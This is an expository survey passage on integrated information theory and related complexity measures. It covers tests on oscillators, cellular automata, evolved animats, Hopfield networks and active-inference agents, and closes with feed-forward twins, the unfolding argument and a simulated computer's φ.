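As the noise in the two units became more similar, integrated synergy, causal density and the decoding-based measure all fell to zero. The geometric measure didn't change, and stochastic interaction grew without limit. Whole-minus-sum integrated information became negative, and its values can be checked by hand. The two units together always give 0.74 bits about their next state. With independent noise, each unit alone gives 0.31 bits about its own next state, and subtracting both amounts from the total leaves 0.12 bits. When the noise is almost identical, each unit alone gives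 nearly all of the 0.74 bits, so the result approaches −0.74.

Mediano, Seth and Barrett then compared six networks of eight units, all scaled to the same overall coupling strength. Two of the networks, one with weighted connections and one with equal connections, came from an earlier search for wiring with high whole-minus-sum values. They considered only splits into two groups of four and made no correction for size, so that differences in the partition search would not affect the comparison. The table ranks the networks, with 1 for the highest value. The small-world index in the last row depends only on the wiring and is high when a network has tight local clusters and short paths between distant units.

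| Measure | One-way ring | Optimised, weighted | Optimised, equal | Two-way ring | Small-world | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric; integrated synergy | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Whole-minus-sum; decoding-based | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Stochastic interaction; causal density | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Small-world index | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The fully connected network scores lowest on all six measures, and the one-way ring and the weighted optimised network have the two highest scores. The order of the other networks varies between measures. The ring's high rank is surprising because it has the simplest wiring and the lowest small-world index. Its rank also depends on the coupling strength, since the two optimised networks have the highest whole-minus-sum values when coupling is weaker.

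In random networks with a fixed overall coupling strength, every measure except the geometric one was highest at an intermediate density of connections. Mediano, Seth and Barrett conclude that the results for integrated synergy, the decoding-based measure and causal density are consistent with these measures reflecting both integration and differentiation. They call whole-minus-sum integrated information erratic, and find that stochastic interaction mostly follows shared noise and the geometric measure mostly follows coupling.

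Even the three favoured measures weren't consistent across tests. The decoding-based measure fell with shared noise in the two-unit network but rose with it in the random networks. All the simulations were linear and Gaussian, and the comparison didn't include exact φ. Mediano, Seth and Barrett themselves warn against treating any of these measures as an approximation to the theory's own measure.

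### Redundancy and synergy

The measures disagree partly because they treat redundancy and synergy differently. C_N doesn't distinguish between the two. It is 1.5 bits for both the four copies of one bit, which are redundant, and the four-unit parity system, which is synergistic.

The O-information of Rosas and colleagues separates them by subtracting the dual total correlation from the total correlation. The dual total correlation is the entropy of the whole system minus the uncertainty that remains about each unit when all the others are known, summed over all units. The four copies have a total correlation of 3 bits and a dual total correlation of 1 bit, so their O-information is +2 bits. The parity system has the reverse values, so its O-information is −2 bits.

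The sum of the two values is 4 bits in both systems. Rosas and colleagues found that this sum correlated with C_N at more than 0.97 across randomly chosen probability distributions. C_N therefore mostly reflects the strength of the dependence, while the O-information shows which type dominates. For n binary units, only n copies of the same bit reach the maximum O-information, n − 2 bits, and only the parity system reaches the minimum, 2 − n bits.

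An O-information of zero is ambiguous. Two independent copied pairs score zero because each variable depends only on its copy. A system of a, b, a XOR b and a copy of a also scores zero, but because the redundancy of the copies cancels the synergy of the XOR. *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* (2026) likewise notes that values near zero can mean either weak dependence or strong effects that cancel.

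### Splitting information over time into sixteen pieces

The O-information describes a system at a single moment, while integrated information decomposition (ΦID) separates redundancy from synergy in the information a system's present carries about its future. ΦID builds on an earlier method that splits the information two sources give about one target into four pieces: redundant information, information unique to each source, and synergistic information.

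*Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) applies this split to both the earlier and the later state of a pair of units. Information can take any of the four forms at each of the two moments, which gives sixteen pieces. Information that is unique to unit 1 at first and unique to unit 2 later has moved between the units. Information that is synergistic at both moments is carried only by the two units together.

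Standard information theory doesn't determine the sizes of these sixteen pieces because it gives only nine equations, one for each mutual information between the units at the first moment (unit 1, unit 2 or both) and the units at the second. A definition of redundancy for a single target adds six more equations. *Beyond integrated information* (2019) states that the sixteen values become unique once the analyst also defines the piece that is redundant at both moments.

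A common choice is the minimum rule, which sets redundant information equal to the smallest amount that any one source provides. For two units, the information that is redundant at both moments is then the smallest of four mutual informations, each between one unit's earlier state and either unit's later state.

Mediano and colleagues illustrate the pieces with three systems of two binary units. Each system has a whole-minus-sum value of 1 bit and exactly one nonzero piece, different for each system. In the first, unit 2 copies unit 1's previous state and unit 1 is random, so the system transfers unique information. In the second, unit 1 becomes the XOR of both previous states and unit 2 is random, so synergistic information becomes unique information. The third is the system in which only the units' agreement or disagreement persists, so synergistic information stays synergistic. Its causal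 density is zero because neither unit's past helps to predict the other.

ΦID also explains the negative values. Each unit's information about its own future includes the piece that is redundant at both moments. Whole-minus-sum integrated information subtracts both units' contributions, so it subtracts this piece twice although the whole contains it only once. The corrected measure, Φ_R, adds it back:

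Φ_R = I(X; X′) − Σ I(Mₖ; Mₖ′) + min I(Mᵢ; Mⱼ′),

where the minimum covers every choice of one group earlier and one group later. For the two units that show the same unchanging bit, this gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

### Tests on oscillators and cellular automata

In *Integrated Information as a Common Signature of Dynamical and Information-Processing Complexity* (2021), Mediano, Rosas and colleagues tested whether Φ_R is high in systems that researchers already regard as complex. They simulated eight communities of 32 oscillators, with stronger coupling within communities than between them. Varying one parameter, the phase lag, moved the network from disorder to full synchrony. They recorded each community as on whenever its synchrony exceeded 0.8, so the analysis used eight binary signals.

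Across 1,500 simulations, Φ_R was zero in disordered networks, peaked sharply at the transition and fell as the communities synchronised. Near the transition, communities repeatedly moved in and out of synchrony. The entropy of the eight signals peaked at the same place but over a wider range. When the researchers compared states further apart in time, the total predictive information fell while Φ_R rose, so long-range predictions depended more on knowing the communities' joint state.

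Randomly flipping 5% of the recorded values reduced Φ_R by about 70%, although its peak stayed in the same place. Two recordings of the same system can therefore give very different values of Φ_R if one is slightly noisier.

The second test used elementary cellular automata, rows of on/off cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Stephen Wolfram sorted their rules into four classes, from those that settle into a uniform state to those with lasting, interacting patterns. Φ_R was much higher in the two more complex classes than in the two simpler ones, but it barely separated chaotic rules from those with lasting patterns. In the simpler classes it was often negative, even after the correction.

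In a larger family of automata, Φ_R peaked between order and chaos but stayed above zero in the chaotic range. Mediano and colleagues explain that the rule lets an observer perfectly predict the middle cells of any block from the block's previous state. Cutting the block in two leaves fewer predictable cells, so Φ_R is positive even without lasting patterns.

They also looked for the source of the high values in two rules, and found that integrated information was high at static patterns, at moving patterns and where patterns collided. This analysis used the uncorrected whole-minus-sum measure because no corrected version existed for single points in space and time. Simpler quantities can also pick out complex behaviour in each system, such as the variance of synchrony in the oscillators, but the argument for Φ_R is that the same formula works in both systems.

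### Too many pieces and no agreed redundancy

Two units have four types of information at each moment, three have 18, four have 166 and five have 7,579. ΦID pairs every type at the first moment with every type at the second, a structure that *The Fast Möbius Transform* (2024) describes as the product of two decompositions. The number of pieces is therefore 16 for two units, 324 for three, 27,556 for four and about 57 million for five. Analysts can keep to 16 pieces in larger systems by treating the system as two groups, as Φ_R does.

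The choice of redundancy function is a deeper problem. Varley notes that researchers have proposed many, and that they can give very different results. The minimum rule compares only amounts, so it can count information as redundant when two units carry equal amounts of entirely different information.

Suppose two unconnected binary units each keep their own state forever. We would expect two pieces of 1 bit each, one for the information each unit stores. The minimum rule gives those two pieces, but it also gives 2 bits of information that is synergistic at both moments, two other pieces of 1 bit, and four pieces of −1 bit. These errors cancel in the sum, so Φ_R is still correctly zero, but the individual pieces are less trustworthy than the total.

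Gaussian assumptions create a different error. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) generated data with dependence among three or more variables, then fitted models with only pairwise interactions, using a Gaussian model for continuous data. The models reproduced the averages and covariances to within about 1%, but overestimated O-information and underestimated the total amount of dependence. Together these errors indicate missing synergy, and they grew with the number of variables.

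Synergy may also be more common than recordings suggest. Liardi and colleagues prove that the average O-information of randomly chosen systems, binary or Gaussian, falls without limit as the number of variables grows. With eight Gaussian variables, they had to generate more than 1,000 random systems to find one dominated by redundancy. They leave open whether the same is true of real systems, since evolution, for example, may favour redundancy as protection against errors.

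### An estimator without the Gaussian assumption

Until 2026, methods for computing ΦID worked only for discrete or Gaussian data. *DIPHINE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2026) introduced a neural network that estimates all nine mutual informations from non-Gaussian continuous data. The network is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data. Comparing how it removes noise with and without the earlier state as input gives the mutual information between the earlier and later states. The program then calculates the sixteen pieces with the minimum rule.

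Galeano Muñoz and colleagues first tested DIPHINE on Gaussian systems with known answers. Three of these had two variables. In one system the variables influenced each other, in another only one influenced the other, and in the third they were uncoupled. After training on 100,000 time points, the average error in the mutual informations was 0.010 to 0.012 nats. For comparison, the variables in the uncoupled system give 0.34 and 0.51 nats about their own next values. The error was smallest, about 0.001 nats, for the piece that is redundant at both moments, and largest, 0.018 to 0.036 nats, for the piece that is synergistic at both. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues prove that the synergistic piece combines errors from four or six of the nine estimates, while the redundant piece depends on only one.

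DIPHINE's accuracy fell in larger systems. With ten variables in each of the two groups, its average error in the mutual informations was 0.058 to 0.079 nats. At that size, it still estimated the pieces better than four older methods in a test that varied the coupling strength. With five variables per group, an older method called InfoNCE was more accurate, although the paper's text says that DIPHINE "pulls ahead" at that size. The paper reports an average error for the pieces of 0.007 to 0.010 nats for InfoNCE and 0.012 to 0.019 nats for DIPHINE.

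To test other kinds of data, Galeano Muñoz and colleagues stretched or compressed each variable of the Gaussian systems separately. This doesn't change any of the mutual information values, so the right answers were still known. One transformation hardly affected accuracy, while another increased the errors, most of all in the coupled system. Neither adds new dependence among three or more variables, so these tests don't show how well DIPHINE would recover the synergy that Gaussian models miss.

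DIPHINE was also applied to recordings of breathing and heartbeat intervals from healthy people at rest. Younger people had more information transfer in both directions, especially from breathing to heartbeat, which fits earlier findings that this coupling weakens with age. The largest of the sixteen pieces were the information each signal stored about itself and the information that was synergistic at both moments. Under the minimum rule, two unconnected signals that each predict their own future also produce large values for these pieces, so a large synergistic piece alone isn't evidence that heart and breathing act as a whole.

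## Do the values rise when small networks evolve or learn a task?

The values usually rise when small networks evolve to perform a task, and they rise more when the task requires memory. But networks with no integrated information have solved some of the same tasks equally well, so a rising value doesn't show that integration caused the improvement.

Most of these experiments use animats, simulated animals whose behaviour a small network controls. Each animat has a genome, a string of numbers that specifies the network's wiring. In each generation, a program scores the animats on a task, copies the genomes of high scorers more often, and adds random mutations. In most of the experiments, selection depends only on this score, called fitness, so any rise in integration is either useful for the task or a by-product.

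*Environment and behavior influence the complexity of evolved neural networks* (Seth and Edelman, 2004) applied C_N to networks that had to keep a simulated eye pointed at a target. Networks that evolved in rich conditions had higher C_N and behaved more flexibly and robustly than those that evolved in simple ones. C_N depended on both the surroundings and the simulated head and eye. These results show that complex activity can accompany flexible behaviour, but they don't establish that flexible behaviour requires complex activity.

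### Finding a way through a maze

In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved animats to move through a maze of parallel walls, each with one door. In each doorway, a sensor shows whether the next door is to the right. The signal disappears when the animat leaves the doorway, so using it requires at least one bit of memory. Each animat's controller had 12 on/off units: six sensors, two motors and four internal units. The researchers ran evolution 64 times, with 300 animats per generation, and compared the networks at generation 49,000.

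Their Φ is stochastic interaction across the weakest partition, which they chose with a correction for size. They calculated it from the states that occurred while the animats moved through mazes, and took the highest value for any set of units. It correlated with fitness more strongly than any other measure they tested.

| Measure | Rank correlation with fitness |
|---|---|
| Φ of the highest-scoring set of units | 0.94 |
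| Stochastic interaction, with each unit as its own group | 0.78 |
| Total correlation | 0.78 |
| Information that the sensors give about the motors one step later | 0.63 |
| Whole-minus-sum integrated information, with each unit as its own group | 0.55 |
| Information between successive states of the whole network | 0.34 |

The low correlation in the last row suggests that Φ wasn't high simply because the fitter networks processed more information overall. But networks that used the doorway signal generally reached more than 70% of the maximum fitness, while the others stayed below about 60%. Much of the correlation between Φ and fitness may therefore come from whether a network had evolved one bit of memory.

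The fittest controller reached 88%, compared with 93% for a hand-written one. The fittest controller used only one of its four internal units, which stored the doorway signal by feeding back to itself, and its central navigation circuit was feed-forward. Another controller relied on a loop between its motors and its memory unit, but reached only 74%.

The highest-scoring sets usually contained only sensors and motors, though they occasionally included the memory unit. Under the 2014 and later versions of the theory, a complex couldn't include these sensors, because nothing inside the network affects them. The 2011 measure can include them because it also counts correlations between units at the same moment, such as when two sensors detect the same wall. The 2011 measure's strong correlation with fitness is therefore not evidence about the current φ.

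#### A minimum that rises with fitness

Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the maze experiment with 126 new runs of 60,000 generations. They measured the same kind of state-averaged Φ every 1,000 generations. Across the final networks, its correlation with fitness was 0.79, compared with 0.94 in the original experiment. Within single runs, the correlation varied widely around an average of 0.69.

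A plot of Φ against fitness showed why the correlation varied so much. The minimum Φ at each level of fitness rose with fitness, but there was no visible maximum, so networks with the same fitness could have very different values. A controller that the researchers designed by hand had a Φ of 1.68 bits, just above the minimum for its fitness. Extra complexity carried no penalty for the animats in this simulation, but in a real animal it would use energy.

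Joshi and colleagues conclude that a network needs some minimum complexity to reach a given fitness. But the minimum also rose with fitness for the other three measures they tested, including the mutual information between sensors and motors. An animat can't navigate unfamiliar mazes if its movements don't depend on what it senses, so we should expect some minimum even for measures unrelated to integration.

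They also tested what happens without selection. After 45,000 generations of normal evolution in 64 runs, the highest fitness was 91% and the highest Φ was 1.57 bits. They then chose parents at random, and within 1,000 generations the highest values fell to 0.03% and 0.12 bits. Selection for fitness was therefore maintaining Φ as well. However, unchecked mutations destroy useful wiring of every kind, so this test can't show that integration made the animats fit.

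### Can networks without integration do the same task?

A more direct check is to look for successful networks with a Φ of zero. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) did this in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments*, using the 2014 version of Φ. They calculated Φ from the full transition probabilities, then averaged it over the states each animat entered during the task.

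In these tasks, the animat moves left or right beneath a falling block and has to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. It has two sensors with a gap between them, two motors and up to four internal units, all deterministic. The blocks also drift sideways, so the animat must compare sensor readings from at least two moments to tell which way a block is moving.

The four tasks require different amounts of memory. In Task 1, only the larger blocks can activate both sensors at once, so a single reading can distinguish the two sizes. In Tasks 2 and 3, the animat must combine readings to work out a block's size, and Task 4 requires a memory of at least three time steps. Each task had 50 runs of evolution, each lasting 60,000 generations.

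| Task | Catch | Avoid | Average final fitness | Runs ending with perfect fitness | Perfect runs with Φ = 0 | Best fitness with Φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 13 | 7 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 22 | 6 | 100% |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 83% | 0 | – | 96.1% |
| 4 | 3, 6 | 4, 5 | 80% | 0 | – | 89.8% |

Integration was unnecessary for the first two tasks. In one run of Task 1, a controller became integrated and then lost its integration as its fitness jumped. In another run, an integrated complex formed shortly before fitness jumped from 87.5% to 100%.

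The share of perfect controllers that were integrated rose from 6 of 13 in Task 1 to 16 of 22 in Task 2. This comparison is weak because there were so few runs. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 16% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Average Φ across all 50 runs of each task was also higher in Task 2, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

The evidence for a benefit is strongest in Task 4. The fittest controller scored 97.7% and had an average Φ of 1.13. All eight controllers that scored above 90% were integrated, while the best one with a Φ of zero scored 89.8%. This doesn't prove that four internal units must form an integrated whole to solve Task 4, because evolution may have missed a solution without integration.

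#### Memory, size and integration

Without feedback, a network can hold an input for several steps only by passing it along a chain of units. With four internal units, that chain is short. Loops let the same units store information and combine it in more ways. Albantakis and colleagues note that a network with a Φ of zero could solve any task if it had enough units and time steps. On this account, integration lets a network solve a task with fewer units, so its advantage is greater when fewer are available.

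The perfect controllers with a Φ of zero in Task 1 had memory. Each of their two internal units had a connection to itself, but such loops don't count as integration in the 2014 version because a single unit can't be divided. The experiment therefore compares memory held in separate units with memory spread over units that influence one another.

The number of irreducible mechanisms correlated with fitness more strongly than Φ did. A mechanism here is any set of units whose causes and effects can't be explained by its parts separately. The researchers counted mechanisms in the entire controller, whether or not they belonged to one integrated complex. During evolution, this number had an average rank correlation with fitness of 0.38 in Task 1 and 0.71 in Task 4, compared with 0.11 and 0.50 for Φ. Fitter networks tended to have more distinct internal functions, but these functions didn't always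 form a single integrated complex.

Integrated solutions may also be more common. Among the perfect controllers that ever appeared in Task 1, those with a Φ above zero had 341 different transition tables, while those with a Φ of zero had 60. Integrated controllers were also more likely to keep working after a mutation. Evolution could therefore favour them even where they perform no better.

Later versions of the theory would change the results of this check. Under the 2023 rules, a unit that drives itself can be a complex on its own, so some of the controllers with a Φ of zero could have a positive φ. Under the 2026 refinement, every controller has a φ of zero, at least when each unit is treated separately, because all the units are deterministic. The contrast between integrated and unintegrated solutions therefore holds only under the 2014 measure, not the current one.

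#### Better sensors can replace integration

The amount of memory an animat needs also depends on how much it can sense. When Albantakis and colleagues disabled one of the two sensors in Task 1, the animats evolved higher Φ than those with both, although their average fitness fell to 83%. The four best controllers all reached 98.4% fitness, but one of them had no integrated complex.

Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2020), in *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*, found the same trade-off in a different task. Groups of up to 72 animats had to move between two rooms without colliding. The researchers ran evolution 30 times for each set-up, again used the 2014 version of Φ, and then tested the animats in groups and surroundings they hadn't evolved in. When animats had only one sensor for walls and one for other animats, the set-ups that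 coped best with different group sizes also had high Φ. Animats with three sensors of each kind coped even better with the changes, but their networks weren't integrated.

In this experiment, animats that evolved alone reached the highest fitness in their own environment but had lower values of Φ than those that evolved in groups of 36 or of random size. They also coped worst when the researchers put them in groups. Animats in groups have to avoid each other as well, so the comparison suggests that Φ depends more on what a task requires than on how well an animat performs it.

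One set-up tested feedback more directly by preventing the motors from influencing the rest of the network. These animats had four internal units, but evolved lower fitness than animats with only two internal units and working feedback from the motors. Both kinds had four units that could store information, so memory capacity alone doesn't explain the difference. But the internal units could still form loops in both set-ups, so this didn't test purely feed-forward networks. A few animats without motor feedback did as well as the average animat in the other group.

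#### When the task changes

Integration might help an animat adapt to new conditions even if it doesn't help with the current task. In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) selected controllers that already performed a block-catching task perfectly, some with Φ above zero and some with Φ of zero. They then added blocks of new sizes and evolved the controllers for another 30,000 generations.

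When the new rules were consistent with the old ones, the integrated controllers lost less fitness at first, recovered faster and still had higher fitness at the end. This is better evidence of a benefit than a correlation would be, because both groups started with the same fitness. But the integrated controllers also had many irreducible mechanisms, so the advantage could come from having more functions to build on. Albantakis and Tononi also tried changes that were neutral or that reversed the old rules, but they report an advantage only for consistent changes.

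### Does rewarding the measure help?

If integration helps networks solve tasks, evolution should find good solutions faster when it rewards integration as well as performance. Schossau and colleagues tested this using stochastic interaction with each unit as its own group. They multiplied each animat's usual fitness by

1 + κ/κₘₐₓ,

where κ is its value on the measure and κₘₐₓ is the highest value theoretically possible. The reward could therefore at most double an animat's fitness. A mutation that raised the measure but not yet the performance now had a better chance of surviving, and later mutations could build on it.

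The experiment used two tasks, each with 128 runs of 10,000 generations. One was a block-catching task, for which only about 10% of populations had found a perfect solution in earlier work. In the other, a network of deterministic gates had to produce as unpredictable a sequence of zeros and ones as possible. Rewarding stochastic interaction improved performance on both tasks.

In the block-catching task, however, rewarding a longer genome or sparser wiring helped more than rewarding stochastic interaction. A longer genome can specify more gates, but the resulting network need not be integrated. Rewarding stochastic interaction may therefore help by encouraging evolution to keep useful raw material, which other rewards can also do. Rewarding sparse wiring reduced performance in the random-number task, so it did not help in every case.

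Schossau and colleagues also evolved networks by selecting only for the measure. The measure rose as expected, but the networks got only very slightly better at generating random numbers. Networks can therefore evolve a high value without becoming good at this task.

### Storing patterns in a Hopfield network

Evolution changes a network's wiring through mutation and selection, while learning adjusts its connections according to a rule. *Comparing Information-Theoretic Measures of Complexity in Boltzmann Machines* (Kanwal, Grochow and Ay, 2017) examines how noise affects several measures in networks with random weights, and then how one of those measures changes during learning.

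Kanwal, Grochow and Ay use "Boltzmann machine" to mean a recurrent network of units that take the value +1 or −1. At each step, the more positive a unit's weighted input, the more likely it is to become +1. A single setting controls how closely the units follow their inputs, from completely random to fully deterministic. They used networks of five units and calculated total correlation and geometric integrated information, as well as whole-minus-sum integrated information and stochastic interaction with each unit as its own group.

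When all the weights were positive, stochastic interaction and geometric integrated information were highest at an intermediate level of noise. Total correlation kept rising as the noise decreased, and whole-minus-sum integrated information was sometimes negative. With both positive and negative weights, the results often differed. In one network, stochastic interaction kept rising as the noise decreased, while geometric integrated information fell to zero. In another, all four measures stayed above zero without noise, because the network kept cycling through states instead of settling into one.

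The learning experiment used Hopfield networks, which store patterns as states to which the network returns when it starts from something similar. Kanwal, Grochow and Ay set the weights by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between two units that have the same value in a pattern and weakens it if their values differ:

wᵢⱼ = (1/T) Σ ξᵢξⱼ.

The sum runs over the T stored patterns, and ξᵢ is the value of unit i in a pattern. They added random patterns one at a time and averaged the results over 100 trials. In noisy networks of nine units, stochastic interaction rose on average as the number of patterns increased. For deterministic networks of 9 and 12 units, they used the highest stochastic interaction that any steady pattern of activity could give, which also rose towards its upper limit of one bit per unit.

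Kanwal and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that more information flows through the network as it learns. But in a deterministic network, a correctly stored pattern adds nothing to the measure. When the network rests in that pattern, each unit's state stays the same, so its present state perfectly predicts its next one and stochastic interaction is zero. This holds however many patterns the network stores this way. A high value must therefore come from activity that doesn't settle, such as a cycle between states.

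The trend also depended on updating all the units at once. When they updated at separate times, as in Hopfield's original model, there was no clear overall trend. Updating one unit at a time prevents many of the cycles that occur when all units change together, which may explain the difference. A Hopfield network can reliably store only a limited number of patterns, so a value that rises with each added pattern doesn't show that the network's memory is improving.

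### Agents that learn to predict

In *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (dated 2024 but released in 2026), Langer, van Oostrum and Ay tested newer versions of the theory on agents that learn during their lifetime. In active inference, an agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions that should lead to preferred observations. Free energy measures how well the agents predict. Here it is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that an agent assigned to what it then observed, so lower free energy means better prediction.

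Each agent moved around a racetrack for 50,000 steps and had to avoid touching the walls. Its internal model had two, three or four binary units, with 1,000 agents of each size. To make learning easier, the researchers used samples to estimate the link between internal states and observations instead of having the agents learn it. They applied the integrated-information measures to the internal model, so the results describe how its variables depend on one another rather than the wiring of a physical controller.

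They compared total correlation with four measures of integrated information: the 2014 Φ, the 2023 φ and Φ, and a simpler measure of their own. The simpler measure sums, over all units, the information that the other units' present states add about a unit's next state once its own present state and outside influences are known. With four units, lower free energy went with much higher values of this measure and of total correlation. The relationship was weaker for the 2014 Φ and weaker still for the 2023 measures. All these relationships strengthened as the number of units increased from two to four.

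The result for total correlation is weak evidence about integration inside the model, because the calculation also included the agent's observations and actions. An agent can predict its observations only if they depend on its internal states, so total correlation should rise as prediction improves. The 2014 and 2023 measures are calculated from the internal units alone. Langer and colleagues compared these measures with the agent's surprise at individual observations and found correlations between 0 and −0.3 for the 2014 Φ, between 0 and −0.2 for the 2023 Φ, and about zero for φ.

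Good prediction was also almost unrelated to avoiding walls. The rank correlation between free energy and success was 0.02 for two units, −0.06 for three and −0.07 for four. Some agents had very low free energy but almost no success. An agent that touches a wall gets stuck and can only turn on the spot, which probably makes its observations easy to predict. After the researchers removed agents with a final success rate below 2%, the correlations were −0.10, −0.33 and −0.27, so the remaining agents tended to succeed somewhat more often if they predicted better.

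## What do the measures say about feed-forward networks and computers?

The current version of φ is zero for every network without loops, even if the network behaves exactly like one whose φ is positive. This restriction doesn't apply to C_N, which depends only on how the units' activity is correlated. Computers contain loops, and their φ depends on what the analyst counts as a unit.

φ is zero in a feed-forward network because the network has no loops. A path traced backward from any unit to one of its inputs, then to an input of that unit, and so on, can never return to a unit it has already visited. In a finite network, the path must therefore end at a unit that receives nothing from the others. As with the first layer of a layered network, cutting that unit's inputs from the rest loses nothing, so φ is zero with or without the correction for size.

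The same argument applies to every smaller set of units in the network. A single unit without a connection to itself can't influence its own next state, so its φ is also zero. A feed-forward network therefore contains no complex of any size.

A network with loops can still have a φ of zero. This happens when the network consists of two rings of units, and one ring drives the other but receives nothing back. Each ring may still be a complex on its own.

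### High neural complexity without loops

Suppose a new coin toss sets each of three source units at every step. Six other units respond one step later: three copy the sources and three compare them in pairs. At any moment, these six units have the same statistics as the earlier mixture of coins and comparisons, so their C_N is also 4.3 bits, close to the limit of 4.5 bits for six binary units.

Yet no signal passes between any of the six units. They are correlated only because they share sources, and φ is zero both for the six and for all nine. C_N can also miss interaction that φ detects, as it did for the two noisy units that copy each other.

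### Two networks with the same behaviour

He and colleagues built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain, each with four units, that respond to an input in exactly the same way. In the recurrent network, each unit computes the parity of the other three, so it should turn on if an odd number of them were on. The units get this right 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. In the chain, the first unit is on or off with equal probability, and each later unit copies the one before it with about 69.7% reliability.

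The input is the state of unit 1, which the experimenter sets. The output is the state, two steps later, of unit 1 in the recurrent network and of unit 3 in the chain. In both systems the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, whatever the starting states of the other units.

In the recurrent network, the input first reaches units 2, 3 and 4, and all three then influence unit 1. The input arrives by an odd number of routes, so it affects the final parity. The starting state of every other unit arrives by two routes and cancels out, leaving only the input and the four units' errors. If a unit is correct with probability p, its fidelity is 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect unit. The four fidelities are 0.56, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70, and their product is 0.155, so the output matches the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or 0.578. The chain has two copying steps, each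 with a fidelity of 0.394, and 0.394² is also 0.155.

The recurrent network has a φ of 0.28 ibits in every state. Its minimum partition cuts all three inputs to the least reliable unit, which is then correct 50% of the time instead of 78%. All four units are correct together with probability 0.44, so the loss is 0.44 × log₂(0.78/0.5), or 0.28 ibits. The chain's φ is zero because its first unit has no inputs.

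Once the two systems have been running for a while, the units' simultaneous states within each system are independent of one another, so C_N is zero for both and doesn't distinguish them.

An experimenter cannot tell the systems apart with any number of input–output trials at the two-step delay, but can do so by recording one unit inside the system. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, it takes about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent network when that is the true system, or about four trials if the experimenter records all four units. Changing the delay also helps. If the chain's output is read one unit further along with each additional step, the probability that the output is on can differ between the systems by up to 48 percentage points after one step and up to 7 points after three.

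#### A feed-forward twin for every network

He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network of the kind they study can be matched by a feed-forward network for any chosen number of steps, T. The feed-forward network has a separate copy of all the units for each moment. The first layer holds the starting state, and each later layer applies the original network's rules to the layer before it. The last layer has the same probabilities as the original network after T steps, but the feed-forward network's φ is zero because nothing influences its first layer.

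The feed-forward twin of a network with n units needs n(T + 1) units to reproduce T steps. For a four-unit network, that is 12 units for two steps and 4,004 for a thousand, so a network with a loop can need far fewer units. The four-unit chain is much smaller than a twin built by this general method because it has to reproduce only one output.

A feed-forward design can sometimes run indefinitely if its parts have memory. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes two circuits that operate the same electronic tollbooth. Both use flip-flops, which each store one bit. The designer chooses which pattern of bits stands for each functional state, and that choice determines the wiring. In the first circuit, the patterns were assigned at random, and the resulting wiring has feedback between the flip-flops and a Φ above zero in every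 state. In the second, the patterns arrange the states in a hierarchy, so influence between the flip-flops runs in only one direction and Φ is zero.

Each flip-flop still depends on its own previous state, so the circuit has loops within its parts. These loops, like those in the animats' self-connected memory units, do not count in the 2014 version, but each flip-flop could count as a small complex in the 2023 version. The whole circuit would have a φ of zero in both versions.

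### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog used such twins to argue against integrated information theory. Researchers test theories of consciousness against what people report, and a report is an output. If a recurrent system and its unfolded, feed-forward twin give the same reports, no test based on reports can support a theory on which only one of them is conscious. Doerig and his colleagues concluded that such theories are either false or scientifically untestable.

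He and colleagues reply that the argument shows only that behaviour can't reveal how a system is implemented. Internal recordings can, as the matched pair shows. This answers the objection about measuring φ, but it doesn't fully answer Doerig and colleagues. Researchers can use recordings to tell which system has the higher φ, but they need separate evidence of which system is conscious to show that φ tracks consciousness.

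*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) presents the reply of the theory's defenders, who argue that healthy adults know from their own experience that their reports are accurate, and that the unfolding argument leaves out this evidence. A substituted system's reports would lack this validation, so they would be weaker evidence. On this view, researchers should test the theory on people and then apply it to other systems. Critics can answer that experimenters have no access to another person's experience, so they still have only reports to work with.

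Another objection is based on a thought experiment in which engineers gradually replace parts of a brain with parts that do the same job but have less integrated information. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) argues that the theory allows the person's experience to fade or change without the person noticing, because every thought and report would stay the same. The paper describes this result as extremely counterintuitive. This is a reason to doubt that Φ can be identified with consciousness, but it doesn't affect the use of Φ to describe how a network is organised.

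### A computer that simulates four units

Tononi and Koch (2014) wrote in *Consciousness* that digital computers would experience "next to nothing", even while running faithful simulations of the human brain. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) tested this on a small scale in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* by designing a simple computer and calculating its integrated information.

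The computer that Marshall, Findlay and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* has 117 binary units and simulates a network of four deterministic binary units, P, Q, R and S. Four of the computer's units, the data registers, hold the simulated states of the network. Other registers store the network's transition table as a program. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among inputs, uses the current state to look up the next one. Buffers hold the result until a clock lets the data registers change. The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the network, and then goes through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

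The four-unit network is a single complex, but the computer as a whole has a φ of zero. A system's φ is zero if at least one way of cutting it loses nothing. For example, if the clock drives the rest of the computer and receives nothing back, cutting the clock's inputs loses nothing. The computer separates into 24 small complexes, each with few distinctions and relations.

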